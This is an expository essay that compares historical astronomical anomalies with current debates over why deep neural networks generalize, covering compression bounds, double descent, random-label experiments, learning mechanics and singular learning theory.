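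The size of the discrepancy doesn't show whether an anomaly needs a new theory. Newton's calculation missed half of the motion of the Moon's perigee, but his law of gravitation didn't need to change. Mercury's anomaly did require a new theory, though its 43 arcseconds per century were less than a tenth of the perihelion's actual advance. A large error doesn't reliably mean a bad calculation either. Dorling describes an experiment by Einstein and Wander de Haas on whether magnetism comes from tiny circulating currents. The result was wrong by a factor of two, and the explanation came later from a new theory, relativistic quantum mechanics. Expert opinion doesn't separate the cases either, since Clairaut and Euler both doubted Newton's law because of the Moon's motion, which it could explain, and Adams and Le Verrier both trusted it to explain Mercury's, which it couldn't.

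Astronomers face the same choice today over galaxies. The outer parts of spiral galaxies rotate faster than the gravity of their visible matter can explain. Most astronomers infer unseen "dark matter", as Le Verrier inferred unseen planets, but in 1983 Mordehai Milgrom proposed changing the law of gravity for very small accelerations. Lahav and Massimi think that the evidence for general relativity justifies keeping it for now, and that we will know which choice was right only in hindsight.

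Newcomb's last years are a fair test of the two useful signs. He had spent much of four decades on two small discrepancies, one in the motion of Mercury's perihelion and the other a slow wave in the Moon's motion, and both were unexplained when he died in 1909. Mercury looked worse for Newton's law, because the Lick cameras had found no planet and the proposed change to the law's exponent had failed to fit the Moon's motion. Nobody had yet described the wave clearly enough to search for its cause. An astronomer weighing this evidence would have doubted the law more because of Mercury, and would have been right. Newcomb had the same evidence but accepted Seeliger's proposal that dust caused Mercury's discrepancy, which a search for planets could not rule out.

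## The view that existing theory already explains deep learning's puzzles

Statisticians long warned that a model with too many adjustable numbers will memorize its training data and do badly on anything new. Deep networks often have more weights than training examples, and many of them fit their training data perfectly, yet they do well on new data. Some researchers concluded that the theory of generalization had to change. Andrew Gordon Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". Wilson works at New York University, and his paper is about three puzzles:

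- Overparametrization: networks with more weights than training examples generalize well, and adding still more weights often helps.
- Benign overfitting: a model fits the noise in its training data perfectly, including wrong labels, and still predicts well.
- Double descent: as a model gets larger, its test error falls, rises and then falls again.

He argues that much simpler models show all three, and that mathematics from the 1980s and 1990s accounts for them. If he is right, these puzzles are explained within existing theory, as the motion of Uranus was.

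### What the old theory led people to expect

One classical measure of a model's complexity is its VC dimension, the largest number of examples for which that type of model can fit every possible set of labels. A theorem connects it to generalization, where *n* is the number of training examples:

> error on new data ≤ training error + roughly √(VC dimension × log n ÷ n)

Large networks can fit even random labels, so their VC dimension is very high and the theorem's upper bound on their error rate comes out above 1. Since no error rate can exceed 1, the theorem then allows any result. The success of deep networks was therefore consistent with the theorem, but it contradicted the further inference that a model without a guarantee would probably fail. One standard textbook warned that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly".

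Bamford defended Newton's law in much the same way, by blaming the assumption that all the planets were known. For deep learning, the doubtful assumption is that a model's complexity depends on its number of weights, or on everything it could have fitted.

### A flexible model that prefers simple answers

Wilson's main example is fitting a curve to points with a polynomial:

> f(x) = w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + … + w₁₅₀x¹⁵⁰

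With 151 weights, this curve can pass through any 151 points at different values of *x*, if necessary by swinging wildly between them. The usual advice is to prevent this by stopping at a low power, such as x². Wilson keeps all the weights but makes the higher ones expensive:

> loss = misfit to the data + (w₀² + 2w₁² + 4w₂² + … + 2¹⁵⁰w₁₅₀²)

A weight of 1 on *x* adds 2 to the loss, the same weight on x¹⁰ adds 1,024, and on x¹⁵⁰ it adds about 10⁴⁵. If the points lie on a straight line, training finds that line, because using higher powers would add more to the loss without improving the fit. If the points are pure noise and the loss counts misfit heavily enough, training uses the higher powers and the curve passes through every point. The same model can therefore memorize noise and still find a simple pattern when there is one.

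He calls this a soft inductive bias. An inductive bias is a tendency to favor some solutions over others that fit the data equally well, and it is soft if it rules nothing out. He also compared a polynomial of order 2, an ordinary one of order 15 and a penalized one of order 15 on data from three curves, with between 10 and 100 training points. Averaged over 100 repetitions, the penalized polynomial did at least as well as the others in every case.

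A well-known 2006 textbook used Bayesian statistics to argue for polynomials of intermediate order. Wilson attributes this result to a bad assumption in the example, that large weights are as likely on high powers as on low ones. Six years before the textbook, Rasmussen and Ghahramani had shown that Bayesian statistics can favor very large models if the assumptions about the weights depend on the model's order.

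Benign overfitting also occurs on real images with methods other than neural networks. Wilson reports an experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. It used a Gaussian process, an older method that predicts from how similar a new example is to the training examples. The Gaussian process fitted every training label, even those that had been deliberately changed. Its accuracy on new photographs was reasonable, but the wrong labels did some harm. Accuracy fell steadily as their number rose, as a neural network's does.

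### Double descent in a linear model

Double descent got its name in 2019, when Mikhail Belkin and colleagues showed it in small neural networks, random forests and other models. Other researchers had already seen it, although Belkin and colleagues speculated about why nobody had. In *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020), Loog, Viering and colleagues trace it to 1989, when Vallet and colleagues produced it with linear regression on artificial data. Opper and colleagues derived part of it mathematically in 1990, and Duin found it in real data in 2000. According to *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023), earlier researchers called aspects of it "peaking".

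A linear model multiplies each feature of an example by a weight and adds up the results. With fewer weights than examples, it usually can't fit every example exactly, so some of the noise averages out. With as many weights as examples, there is normally just one perfect fit, and it may need very large weights. With more weights than examples, infinitely many sets of weights fit perfectly, and the standard method picks the one with the smallest weights.

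A small case shows why this helps. Suppose the correct label always equals the second feature. One training example has features 1 and 1 and the label 1. The other has features 1 and 1.1, but someone recorded its label as 1.2 instead of 1.1. The larger model also gets a third, irrelevant feature, which is 0 for the first example and 1 for the second.

> two weights: w₁ + w₂ = 1 and w₁ + 1.1w₂ = 1.2 → w₁ = −1, w₂ = 2
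>
> three weights: w₁ + w₂ = 1 and w₁ + 1.1w₂ + w₃ = 1.2 → smallest solution: w₁ = 0.49, w₂ = 0.51, w₃ = 0.15

Both models fit the training data perfectly, including the mistake. For a new example with features 1, 2 and 0, the right answer is 2. The model with two weights gives 3 and the model with three gives 1.5, so the larger model is closer. *Least Squares Regression Can Exhibit Under-Parameterized Double Descent* (2023) explains that the peak in larger linear models has the same cause, with the weights becoming very large near the point where the model can only just fit the data. The best possible penalty on large weights removes the peak.

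Wilson connects this to neural networks through effective dimensionality, roughly the number of directions in which a change to the weights would noticeably worsen the fit. In both a linear model and an 18-layer image network, effective dimensionality rose until the model could fit its training data, then fell along with the test error. The linear model is a favorable example, though, because each of its features is a noisy copy of the right answer, so every extra feature also adds new information.

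Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) think that the existing explanations, including those from linear models, don't cover a case they found in deep networks. In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, they looked for double descent over training time instead of model size. They trained three networks on CIFAR-10 after giving 30 percent of the photographs wrong labels. In the largest network, the loss on new photographs rose as the network learned the wrong labels, then began to fall after about 7,000 passes through the data. The two smaller networks fit the wrong labels just as closely but never showed this second fall, so perfect fitting is not enough to make overfitting benign. Wilson's account is consistent with the largest network being the one to recover, but it doesn't explain the timing.

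### A guarantee based on compressed size

Wilson's formal argument uses the countable hypothesis bound, which goes back to the 1980s. A hypothesis is one particular model with all its weights fixed. "Countable" means that someone could list all the possible models one by one, which is true of anything a computer can store. The bound is:

> R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ × √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) ÷ 2n )

- *h* is the trained model.
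- *R(h)* is its average loss on new examples from the same source.
- *R̂(h)* is its average loss on the training examples.
- *Δ* is the width of the range the loss can take, so it is 1 if losses lie between 0 and 1.
- *P(h)* is a weight that someone gives each possible model before seeing the data. These weights add up to at most 1.
- *δ* is the chance that the guarantee fails.
- *n* is the number of training examples.

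The proof is short. For a model chosen in advance, a standard inequality limits the chance that its training loss is misleadingly low by more than some margin *t*:

> chance of being misled by more than t ≤ e^(−2nt²/Δ²)

The proof then gives each model its own margin, just large enough to bring this chance down to *P(h)* × *δ*. The higher a model's prior weight, the smaller its margin. Over all possible models, these chances add up to at most *δ*, so the guarantee holds for whichever model training finds, regardless of the training method.

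To use the bound, Wilson gives each model h a weight P(h) that halves with each extra bit in the model's description. Ideally the description would be the shortest program that produces the model. The length of that program is called the model's Kolmogorov complexity. Nobody can compute it in general, but the size of any compressed file of the model gives an upper limit. Apart from a small correction for the coding, ln(1/P(h)) is then 0.693 times the number of bits in the description.

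Suppose a network trained on 1,000,000 examples has 10 million weights, stored at 32 bits each, and the losses lie between 0 and 1. With *δ* = 0.05, the largest gap between training loss and true loss that the bound allows is:

> stored as 320 million bits: √( (221,807,000 + 3) ÷ 2,000,000 ) = 10.5
>
> compressed to 100,000 bits: √( (69,315 + 3) ÷ 2,000,000 ) = 0.19

The loss can't exceed 1, so a limit of 10.5 on the gap rules nothing out. But if the same network can be compressed to 100,000 bits (12.5 kilobytes) and still make no training errors, then its error on new data is at most 19 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The formula doesn't include the number of weights.

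The bound also distinguishes learning from memorizing. It gives a gap below 1 only if the compressed model takes fewer than about 2.9 bits per training example. A random choice among ten labels contains 3.3 bits of information, so a network that has memorized a million such labels can't be compressed enough to get a guarantee. The VC dimension can't distinguish the two, because it is the same whether a network is trained on real or random labels.

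PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") date from the 1990s and extend the idea from one model to a collection of good ones. They replace ln(1/P(h)) with KL(Q‖P), which measures how far the collection *Q* departs from the prior *P*. If a thousand settings of the weights work equally well, there is no need to specify which one training found, which saves about 10 bits. Wilson cites a 2022 bound of this kind, by Lotfi and colleagues, that guaranteed an error of at most 16.6 percent on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of weights. Researchers have since calculated informative bounds for language models with billions of weights.

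### What Wilson accepts as different

Wilson doesn't think deep learning is fully understood. He considers representation learning its most distinctive feature. Most older methods combine features that someone fixed in advance, whereas a neural network learns its own. For example, two photographs of faces turned at the same angle may have very different pixels, but a network trained to estimate the angle learns to represent them similarly. He says it is "not entirely clear" why networks are so good at this.

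He also mentions mode connectivity. After training the same network twice from different starting points, researchers can often find a path between the two final sets of weights along which the training loss stays close to zero, even though networks along the path make different predictions.

In-context learning is on his list too. Some older methods do something similar, but he says language models can do it on an unprecedented range of tasks. A language model trained only to continue text can forecast a series of numbers about as well as models designed for forecasting. He leaves out grokking because people don't usually present it as conflicting with generalization theory.

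His argument covers only three puzzles, so someone could accept all of it and still think that representation learning or in-context learning needs new concepts.

### Why training finds simple solutions

The bound takes the compressed size as an input, so someone has to train the network and compress it first. It shows that a network will probably generalize if it compresses well, but it doesn't explain why training produced such a network rather than one of the many others that would have fitted the same data but needed millions of bits to describe.

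*Deep learning* (2021), a review of the statistical theory, gives one common answer, which is that the training algorithm favors some of the perfectly fitting models over others. Wilson thinks the algorithm helps but isn't necessary. He argues that in a large network, the weight settings that fit the data and generalize take up far more of the space of possible settings than those that fit but don't generalize. Any method that finds a fit will therefore probably find one that generalizes, unless the method is "actively adversarial". He cites a 2022 experiment in which Chiang and colleagues used "guess and check", drawing weights at random until a network fit the training data. These networks did about as well on new data as networks trained in the usual way.

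Later work has cast doubt on this claim. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that guess and check did worse than gradient descent, and attributed the earlier result to details of the setup. But they could use no more than 32 training examples, because guessing quickly becomes impractical as the number of examples grows. Purely random guesses would match all 32 two-way labels only about once in 4 billion tries.

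*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a simplified network that reconstructs a table of numbers from a few measurements. It proves that guess and check, which draws random weights until some fit the training data, gets worse as the network gets wider, until it does no better than random weights that ignore the data. Guess and check improves as the network gets deeper, until it is perfect. The theorem about width doesn't cover networks that use the common rule of replacing negative totals with zero, but it shows that extra weights don't always favor good solutions.

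Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement. They studied networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1, and used a method from physics to estimate how many settings of the weights had each combination of training and test accuracy. From this they could estimate the test accuracy of a typical network that fit the training data perfectly, without having to find one by guessing weights. The table gives the accuracy of their basic network on new images of handwritten digits.

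| Training examples | Typical network that fits the data | Gradient descent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 points |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 points |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 points |

With 30 examples, most of the networks that fit them were poor, and gradient descent found unusually good ones. With 600, the typical network that fit was much closer to those gradient descent found. The difference shrank in most of the comparisons but didn't disappear, and 600 examples is very few by modern standards.

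There is also new mathematical support for Wilson. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, studied networks with weights drawn at random from all those that fit the data. They assumed that a small network, with width *w* and depth *d*, could explain the data, and that the actual network had a larger width *W* and depth *D*. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they proved that the error is at most:

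> w × d × W × D ÷ n

If the small network is 10 units wide and 3 layers deep, and the actual one is 1,000 wide and 10 deep, the numerator of this fraction is 300,000, although the actual network has about 9 million weights. The numerator can be this much smaller because a large network can imitate a small one in an enormous number of ways, so a randomly chosen one tends to be an imitation. The result assumes that a small network can fit the data, and whether one can depends on the data.

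These results suggest that much of a network's ability to generalize comes from its design, and that gradient descent adds to it, especially when data are scarce. But even if Wilson is completely right on this point, something remains to be explained. Pakman and colleagues object that "most solutions that fit also generalize" comes close to restating the puzzle, and they would rather start from the bias toward simple functions. Wilson calls it an open question why this bias seems to be stronger in larger networks.

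### Whether the theory predicts anything

The undated blog post *Do we know why deep learning generalizes yet?* makes the more basic objection that a generalization bound is a theorem rather than a scientific theory that tries to explain observations. A correct proof settles whether the bound is true, and no experiment can refute it.

The bound also sets only an upper limit on error, so a network that compresses badly and generalizes well doesn't contradict it. A highly compressible network that failed on new data would be surprising, but people would suspect bad luck or test data from a different source rather than the theorem.

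Zhang and Louis (2025) conclude in *Position* that a bound can come close to the true error without identifying its cause. They analyzed the 2022 bounds that Wilson relies on and found that much of the total came from the compressed network's training errors rather than from the term for its complexity. That term also hardly changed as the number of training examples grew. Wilson answers a version of this complaint by saying that compressed networks often perform nearly as well as the originals, and that the more recent bounds for language models don't depend on this kind of compression.

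Two attempts to derive predictions from the theory have done better. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) estimates a network's complexity from its training alone. The researchers train the network on one block of data, measure its loss on the next block, add that block to the training data and repeat. They then add up these losses, subtract the final network's loss on the same data, and treat the remainder as the model's description length. On CIFAR-10 and a similar dataset with 100 classes, this estimate had a correlation above 0.9 with the generalization error. That is less impressive than it sounds, because each new block serves as test data for the network trained on the earlier ones.

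The other attempt comes from Zhang and Louis themselves, who found one PAC-Bayes bound that did much better than the rest. It depends on the probability that random weights would fit the training data, so it can be estimated without training the network. It correctly ranked three sets of images by difficulty and roughly matched how the error fell with more data, which is a success for existing theory. But they calculated it with a Gaussian process, which can't learn its own features, and Wilson considers that ability the most distinctive one neural networks have.

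The Neptune case was convincing because astronomers kept the law of gravity and used it to work out where to find an unknown planet. Wilson's account clearly shares the first feature, since it keeps the mathematics of generalization and changes only the assumption about how to measure complexity. An equivalent of Galle's observation of Neptune is harder to find. The work on double descent from 1989 and 1990 comes closest, since it preceded the discovery in modern networks by decades, but nobody seems to have used it to predict that deep networks would behave the same way. Zahar's amendment, which lets some known facts count as new evidence, could help, since nobody designed these bounds for deep learning. But the theory would still have to predict those facts, and the bounds are only consistent with them.

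Laplace's correction to the speed of sound may be a better comparison than Neptune, because it used a property of air that people could measure without timing sound. Wilson's account would be in a similar position if someone could use a network's design and data to predict, before training, how far the network will compress.

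## The view that deep learning needs a new theory

In early 2016 many theorists expected to find some sense in which trained networks are simple, and to derive guarantees about their performance on new data from it. *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a retrospective essay, credits a single experiment with ending that optimism, although it admits that its title exaggerates. In the experiment, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained ordinary image networks on randomly assigned labels (*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, 2016).

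### Training on random labels

They gave every training photograph in CIFAR-10 one of the ten labels at random, so one frog might be labeled a truck and the next a horse. Learning these labels could not help a network classify new photographs. The researchers kept the networks and training settings the same, and expected training to stall or at least slow sharply. The table shows the accuracy of four networks, where random guessing would be right 10 percent of the time.

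| Network | Weights | Real labels: training | Real labels: new photographs | Random labels: training | Random labels: new photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1.39 million | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Plain, one hidden layer | 1.21 million | 100% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

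The networks memorized the random labels almost perfectly, and training took only about 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as with the real labels. They also fitted the training set when the researchers replaced the photographs with random noise. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, a bigger network learned 95.2 percent of about a million random labels. When the researchers randomized only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted every label, and the error on new photographs rose steadily with the share of random labels.

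One possible explanation for good generalization was regularization, which means measures that discourage memorizing. Two common ones are penalizing large weights and training on randomly cropped copies of each photograph. Using both raised the small Inception network's accuracy on new photographs from 85.75 to 89.05 percent, but the network already did well without them.

### Why capacity bounds became useless

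The standard guarantees of the time had this form:

> error on new data ≤ training error + capacity penalty + small allowance for bad luck

The capacity penalty measures how much the whole class of possible models could fit. One version uses VC dimension. Another, Rademacher complexity, directly measures how well the class can fit noise. Each training example gets a label of +1 or −1 by coin toss. The complexity is the share of these labels that the best-matching model in the class gets right minus the share it gets wrong, averaged over many rounds of tosses.

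If the best model typically matches 55 percent of the tosses, the complexity is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10. A model from that class with no training errors should then get at most about 10 percent of new examples wrong. But if the class can match every toss, the complexity is 1, and the guarantee is only that the error will not exceed 100 percent. Zhang and colleagues had run almost the same test on real networks, which matched nearly every random label.

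The figures for the small Inception network show how bad this is. The capacity penalty depends on the type of network and on the photographs, but not on the labels, so it has to be the same for both runs. Leaving out the small allowance for bad luck:

> random labels: actual error 90.22% ≤ 0% + penalty → penalty ≥ 90.22%
>
> real labels: guaranteed limit = 0% + the same penalty ≥ 90.22%, but actual error = 14.25%

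Calculating the penalty more cleverly could not fix this, because a guarantee that is the same for both runs has to be loose enough to hold for the worse one. Uniform stability, which measures how much the trained model could change if one training example were replaced, has the same problem. It is a worst case over all possible labels, so it is the same for real and random labels.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the experiment counts against a possible defence, that gradient descent only ever reaches a small, simple part of the class. If the reachable part were simple, the networks would have failed to fit the random labels, and their training error would have been high.

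According to *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, the experiment would have supported the older theory if the networks had been unable to fit random labels, or perhaps if they had needed something like 100 times as many steps to do so. But a reader points out that a standard textbook from 2014 already covered PAC-Bayes bounds, which don't treat all the models in a class alike. The experiment doesn't rule out those bounds, and they are part of what Wilson means when he says the older theory suffices.

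### Guarantees that get worse with more data

After 2016, theorists tried to base guarantees on properties of the trained network itself, such as how far training had moved the weights from their starting values or how strongly each layer could stretch its input. A network trained on random labels might score worse on these measures than one trained on real labels, and its guarantee could then be weaker.

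Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, checked how such guarantees change with the amount of data. They trained five-layer networks on images of handwritten digits until the networks classified 99 percent of the training images correctly by a wide margin. With *m* training images, they found:

> actual test error: proportional to 1 ÷ m^0.43
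>
> guaranteed limit: grows at least as fast as m^0.68

With ten times as much data, the actual error fell to about 37 percent of its earlier value, while the guaranteed limit on it became nearly five times as high. The weights moved farther from their starting values as the data grew, and in the formulas this counts as extra complexity. The effect was strongest when the program updated the weights after every image, and weaker when it averaged over larger batches.

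Nagarajan and Kolter blamed uniform convergence, the method of proof that these guarantees share. It requires the training error and the true error to be close for every model in a class at once. To show how this can fail, they invented a task in which a few features carry a weak signal that always points to the right label, and a very large number of others are pure noise. One pass of gradient descent gives a linear model the right weights for the signal, but also stores in the model a trace of the noise from every training example.

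Suppose there are 100 training examples and 100,000 noise features. In their setup, a positive total means that the model is right:

> training example: signal 4 + noise 32 = 36 → right
>
> the same example with its noise reversed: signal 4 − noise 32 = −28 → wrong
>
> new example: signal 4 + noise of about 0, give or take 1 → right

The figures are approximate, because the other examples' noise adds or subtracts about 1 in each case. The model does very well on new examples, whose noise is unrelated to the noise it stored. But it gets every training example wrong if someone reverses the noise.

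This ruins the guarantee because a data set with reversed noise is just as likely as the original. A uniform convergence guarantee can leave out a small share of unlucky data sets, but they must be the same ones for every model. Each model has its own bad data set, and together there are too many to leave out. Nagarajan and Kolter proved that the guaranteed limit is therefore close to 100 percent, even if the class contains only models that gradient descent finds and all of them have tiny test errors.

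They found the same behavior in a real neural network trained to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, one with radius 1 and the other with radius 1.1. The network's test error fell as they added data. Then they moved every training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, and the network got all of them wrong. They suspect that networks in general learn boundaries that are simple on a large scale but bulge around individual training points.

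The proof covers only guarantees that limit the gap between training error and true error in both directions. It doesn't rule out good guarantees for networks trained with a penalty on large weights, or for a simplified copy of the model. In the linear example, deleting the noise weights leaves a small model that is easy to give a guarantee for, but Nagarajan and Kolter object that this wouldn't fully explain why the original model works. The same objection applies to Wilson's guarantees for compressed networks.

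### A mechanics of learning

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (April 2026), Jamie Simon, Daniel Kunin and twelve co-authors propose an approach they call "learning mechanics". They argue that classical theory worked best for simple models with few weights, whose loss has a single valley for gradient descent to find. Deep networks have far more weights and a much more complicated loss, yet they train and generalize better than that theory can guarantee or explain. They want to study the training process itself and predict what typically happens, whereas classical theory gave limits for the worst case.

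They have five kinds of evidence that such a theory is emerging:

- Some simplified networks have exact mathematical solutions.
- Networks become easier to analyze in certain limits, such as infinite width.
- Simple empirical laws describe some overall measurements of a network.
- Researchers can separate and explain the effects of hyperparameters, the settings that people choose before training, such as the step size.
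- Different networks trained on different data often behave alike.

One of the empirical laws concerns sharpness, which is how strongly the loss curves in the direction where it curves most. Imagine a valley in which the loss is *s* × *w*² ÷ 2, where *w* is the distance from the bottom and *s* is the curvature. A step of gradient descent gives:

> new w = w − step size × s × w = (1 − step size × s) × w

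If the step size is 0.1 and the curvature is 15, the multiplier is −0.5, so each step overshoots the bottom but lands half as far from it as before. At a curvature of 25, the multiplier is −1.5 and each step lands farther away. The border between approaching the bottom and moving away from it is at a curvature of 2 ÷ 0.1 = 20.

This is old mathematics, and it suggests keeping the sharpness safely below the border. But in 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that when they calculated each step from the whole training set, the sharpness rose to the border, 2 ÷ step size, and hovered there. Changing the step size moved the plateau to the new border. Later work explained why training doesn't diverge. Once the weights start to swing back and forth, the swings push them toward flatter parts of the loss, which lowers the sharpness again. By 2025 Cohen and colleagues could closely predict the average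 path of the weights in realistic networks. But nobody has a quantitative explanation of why the sharpness rises in the first place, except in simplified networks.

The study of very wide networks has had more practical use. A layer's output is the sum of contributions from all its units, so researchers have to shrink each contribution as they add units. If they divide the final layer's weights by the square root of the width, which is 100 for a layer of 10,000 units, the weights hardly move during training. Theorists can then predict the test error accurately, but the network learns no features. If they divide by the width instead, the weights have to move much more to have the same effect, and the network learns features.

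Greg Yang and colleagues worked out how the other settings should change with width to preserve this kind of learning. Under their recipe, called maximal update parameterization (µP), the best step size for a narrow network should also be close to the best for a wide one. They tested this on transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. With the usual settings, the best step size fell as the networks got wider, but with µP it stayed nearly constant. Companies can therefore tune a small, cheap model and use the results for a large one.

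The group sets a demanding standard for the finished theory. It should start from the rules of training without relying permanently on extra assumptions, and make numerical predictions that people can check by experiment. It should describe training, internal representations and final weights together. It should also be simple enough to give insight, help engineers, and come with a clear account of where it stops working. They call such a theory "paradigm-setting", borrowing Kuhn's language, but they don't ask anyone to abandon statistical theory. They cite the preference for simple functions that Wilson describes as an important principle, and want to know how training produces it.

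### Singular learning theory

*The Shallow Reality of 'Deep Learning Theory'* is more dismissive of classical learning theory, on the grounds that it makes the wrong assumptions and aims for the wrong objectives. The paper says a useful replacement will probably build on singular learning theory. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed this theory, which starts from the fact that many different settings of a network's weights can produce the same behavior.

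Its central quantity is the learning coefficient, λ, which describes how quickly the share of acceptable weight settings shrinks as the standard for fit gets stricter. For example, suppose two models each have two weights, *a* and *b*, between −1 and 1, and the right output is always 0. In one model the loss is *a*² + *b*², so only *a* = *b* = 0 fits perfectly. In the other the loss is (*ab*)², so any setting with either weight at zero fits perfectly.

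| Loss must be below | Share of settings that qualify, loss a² + b² | Share of settings that qualify, loss (ab)² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.79% | 33% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0079% | 5.6% |

An ordinary model with *d* weights has λ = *d* ÷ 2, which is 1 for the model on the left. The model on the right has λ = ½, so by this measure it is as complex as an ordinary model with one weight. A network with millions of weights can also be much simpler than its size suggests.

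The theory also predicts sudden changes as the amount of data grows. In Bayesian learning, which spreads belief over all settings according to how well they fit, the favored region is roughly the one with the lowest value of:

> n × loss + λ × ln n

where *n* is the number of examples. Suppose one region has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 2, and another has a loss of 0.08 and λ = 6. The simpler region wins until there are about 1,460 examples, and then the better-fitting one takes over. In 2023 Zhongtian Chen and colleagues tested this idea on a very small network that compresses its input into two numbers and then reconstructs it. The favored arrangement of weights changed with the amount of data, as the theory indicated. Gradient descent behaved similarly in their experiments, with the loss falling in steps while the estimated learning coefficient rose.

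That agreement matters because the theory is about Bayesian learning, while gradient descent follows a single path and may not end up in the region the formula favors. The theory shows that a very large model doesn't have to generalize badly, but it hasn't yet explained in general why networks trained by gradient descent generalize well.

### Complaints from practitioners and theorists

The most common complaint about this theory is that it has had little to do with the most capable language models. In a podcast by Imbue, an AI company that funds Simon's work, its chief technology officer, Josh Albrecht, says that practitioners have tended to regard theory as "kind of useless or pointless". Simon answers that µP was used a lot around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5 and has since become part of how people think about scaling up models. He also counts the work of scaling teams at large AI companies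 as an early form of theory, because they measure how one setting should change with another and theorists can then look for the reason.

This is a fair answer, but it depends heavily on one example. A toy model of a few linear layers also yields much of µP's advice, so µP's success is weaker evidence for the more elaborate mathematics than it might otherwise be. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* concedes that theory plays little part in everyday deep learning practice, and that understanding language models from the ground up will take a long time. Until then, the group hopes for "local theories" that explain individual parts of the process.

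Because sophisticated theories of training explain so little about language models, some critics instead suspect that the missing knowledge is about the data. No method can generalize well on completely arbitrary data, so there must be something about language and images that networks can use. Simon, Kunin and their co-authors agree that the field needs a theory of data, but think it also needs a theory of how networks learn from it.

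Another complaint is that learning mechanics lowered its aims so far "as to be uninteresting", as the writer puts it in the discussion of *The paper that killed deep learning theory*. The writer thinks a theory of deep learning should have either a clear new insight, comparable to relativity or quantum mechanics, or surprising experimental results. The writer thinks singular learning theory does have such an insight, in its treatment of weight settings that make no difference.

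One reader replied by comparing the field with physics before the Second World War. A physicist studying the Sun's fate had some toy examples, such as the hydrogen atom, and a few useful limits. None of these explained the Sun on its own, but they were steps toward a theory that did. The writer answered that physicists in the 1930s already knew what the Sun was made of and roughly how it produced its energy, and that deep learning has only very rudimentary equivalents of that knowledge. The writer became slightly more positive about the work on wide networks after reading more of it.

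### Whether this is another Mercury

Experiments have not shown any established law to be false, and the case for a new theory would be much stronger if they had. The guarantees based on VC dimension and Rademacher complexity are still correct theorems, and the random-label experiment is consistent with them. It refuted the hope that a network's limited capacity explains its success. Nagarajan and Kolter proved that a whole method can't explain good generalization in certain cases, but the method fails there by giving no useful answer, whereas Newton's theory gave a definite answer for Mercury that was wrong by 43 arcseconds per century.

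Singular learning theory comes closest to correcting an older formula. Statisticians often compare models with a rule that penalizes each one by (*d* ÷ 2) × ln *n*, where *d* is its number of weights. The newer theory replaces *d* ÷ 2 with λ, and the two agree for ordinary models, much as Einstein's theory agrees with Newton's where gravity is weak. But the derivation of the older rule assumes that different weight settings give different models. This is false for neural networks, so anyone who used the rule on one was relying on a false assumption.

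The new work has made quantitative predictions that the older theory couldn't. For example, µP predicted the best step size for a wider network well, which the older theory's guarantees don't cover. By Lakatos's standard this counts as progress, since the prediction was new and experiments confirmed it. But unlike Einstein's 43 arcseconds, it didn't replace a failed prediction of the same quantity. It also doesn't explain why networks generalize.

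Scaling laws would be a harder test. The test loss of large models falls as a power of the amount of data, computing or weights, so the results lie close to a straight line on logarithmic axes. Researchers can measure the slope accurately, but no theory can reliably predict it in realistic cases from the data and the network's design. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* lists this as an open problem and compares such patterns with laws like Robert Boyle's, under which halving a gas's volume doubles its pressure. Boyle's law also went without a full explanation for a long time before physicists derived it from Newton's laws.

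## The view that the contrast does not fit deep learning

Wilson thinks the older theory of generalization is enough, and the researchers developing learning mechanics think the field needs more. Both sides assume that deep learning has anomalies like those of Uranus and Mercury, which could have turned out either to fit the existing theory or to require a new one. There are three reasons to doubt this: people already know the basic equations exactly, the field may have no accepted theory for an observation to contradict, and some of its best-known puzzles hardly occur outside experiments designed to produce them.

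### Equations that nobody doubts

People wrote the rule that updates a network's weights, so no observation could show it to be false in the way that Mercury's orbit showed Newton's law to be false. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* lists the ingredients of a deep learning system as the network's design, the data, the task and the update rule, and researchers can inspect all four. They can also record every weight at every step and repeat the training with one thing changed, whereas Le Verrier could not remove Venus to see how Mercury's orbit would change.

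People don't know how the rule leads to large-scale behavior such as good generalization, so the open work looks more like Clairaut's unfinished calculation of the Moon's motion.

The comparison with Clairaut is only partly right. He could correct his prediction by calculating more carefully. In deep learning, anyone with a big enough computer can do the whole calculation by running the program, and the result can't differ from the observation because it is the observation. Training a network of 10 million weights for 100,000 steps takes a trillion updates to individual weights. Someone could write down every update correctly and still not know why the network does well on new photographs.

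In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) treat this complete record as a perfect explanation of the narrowest kind. It predicts everything that one network does, but it contains no general principle that would help anyone build another. A useful explanation has to be much shorter than the record, and finding it may take concepts that are not in the update rule.

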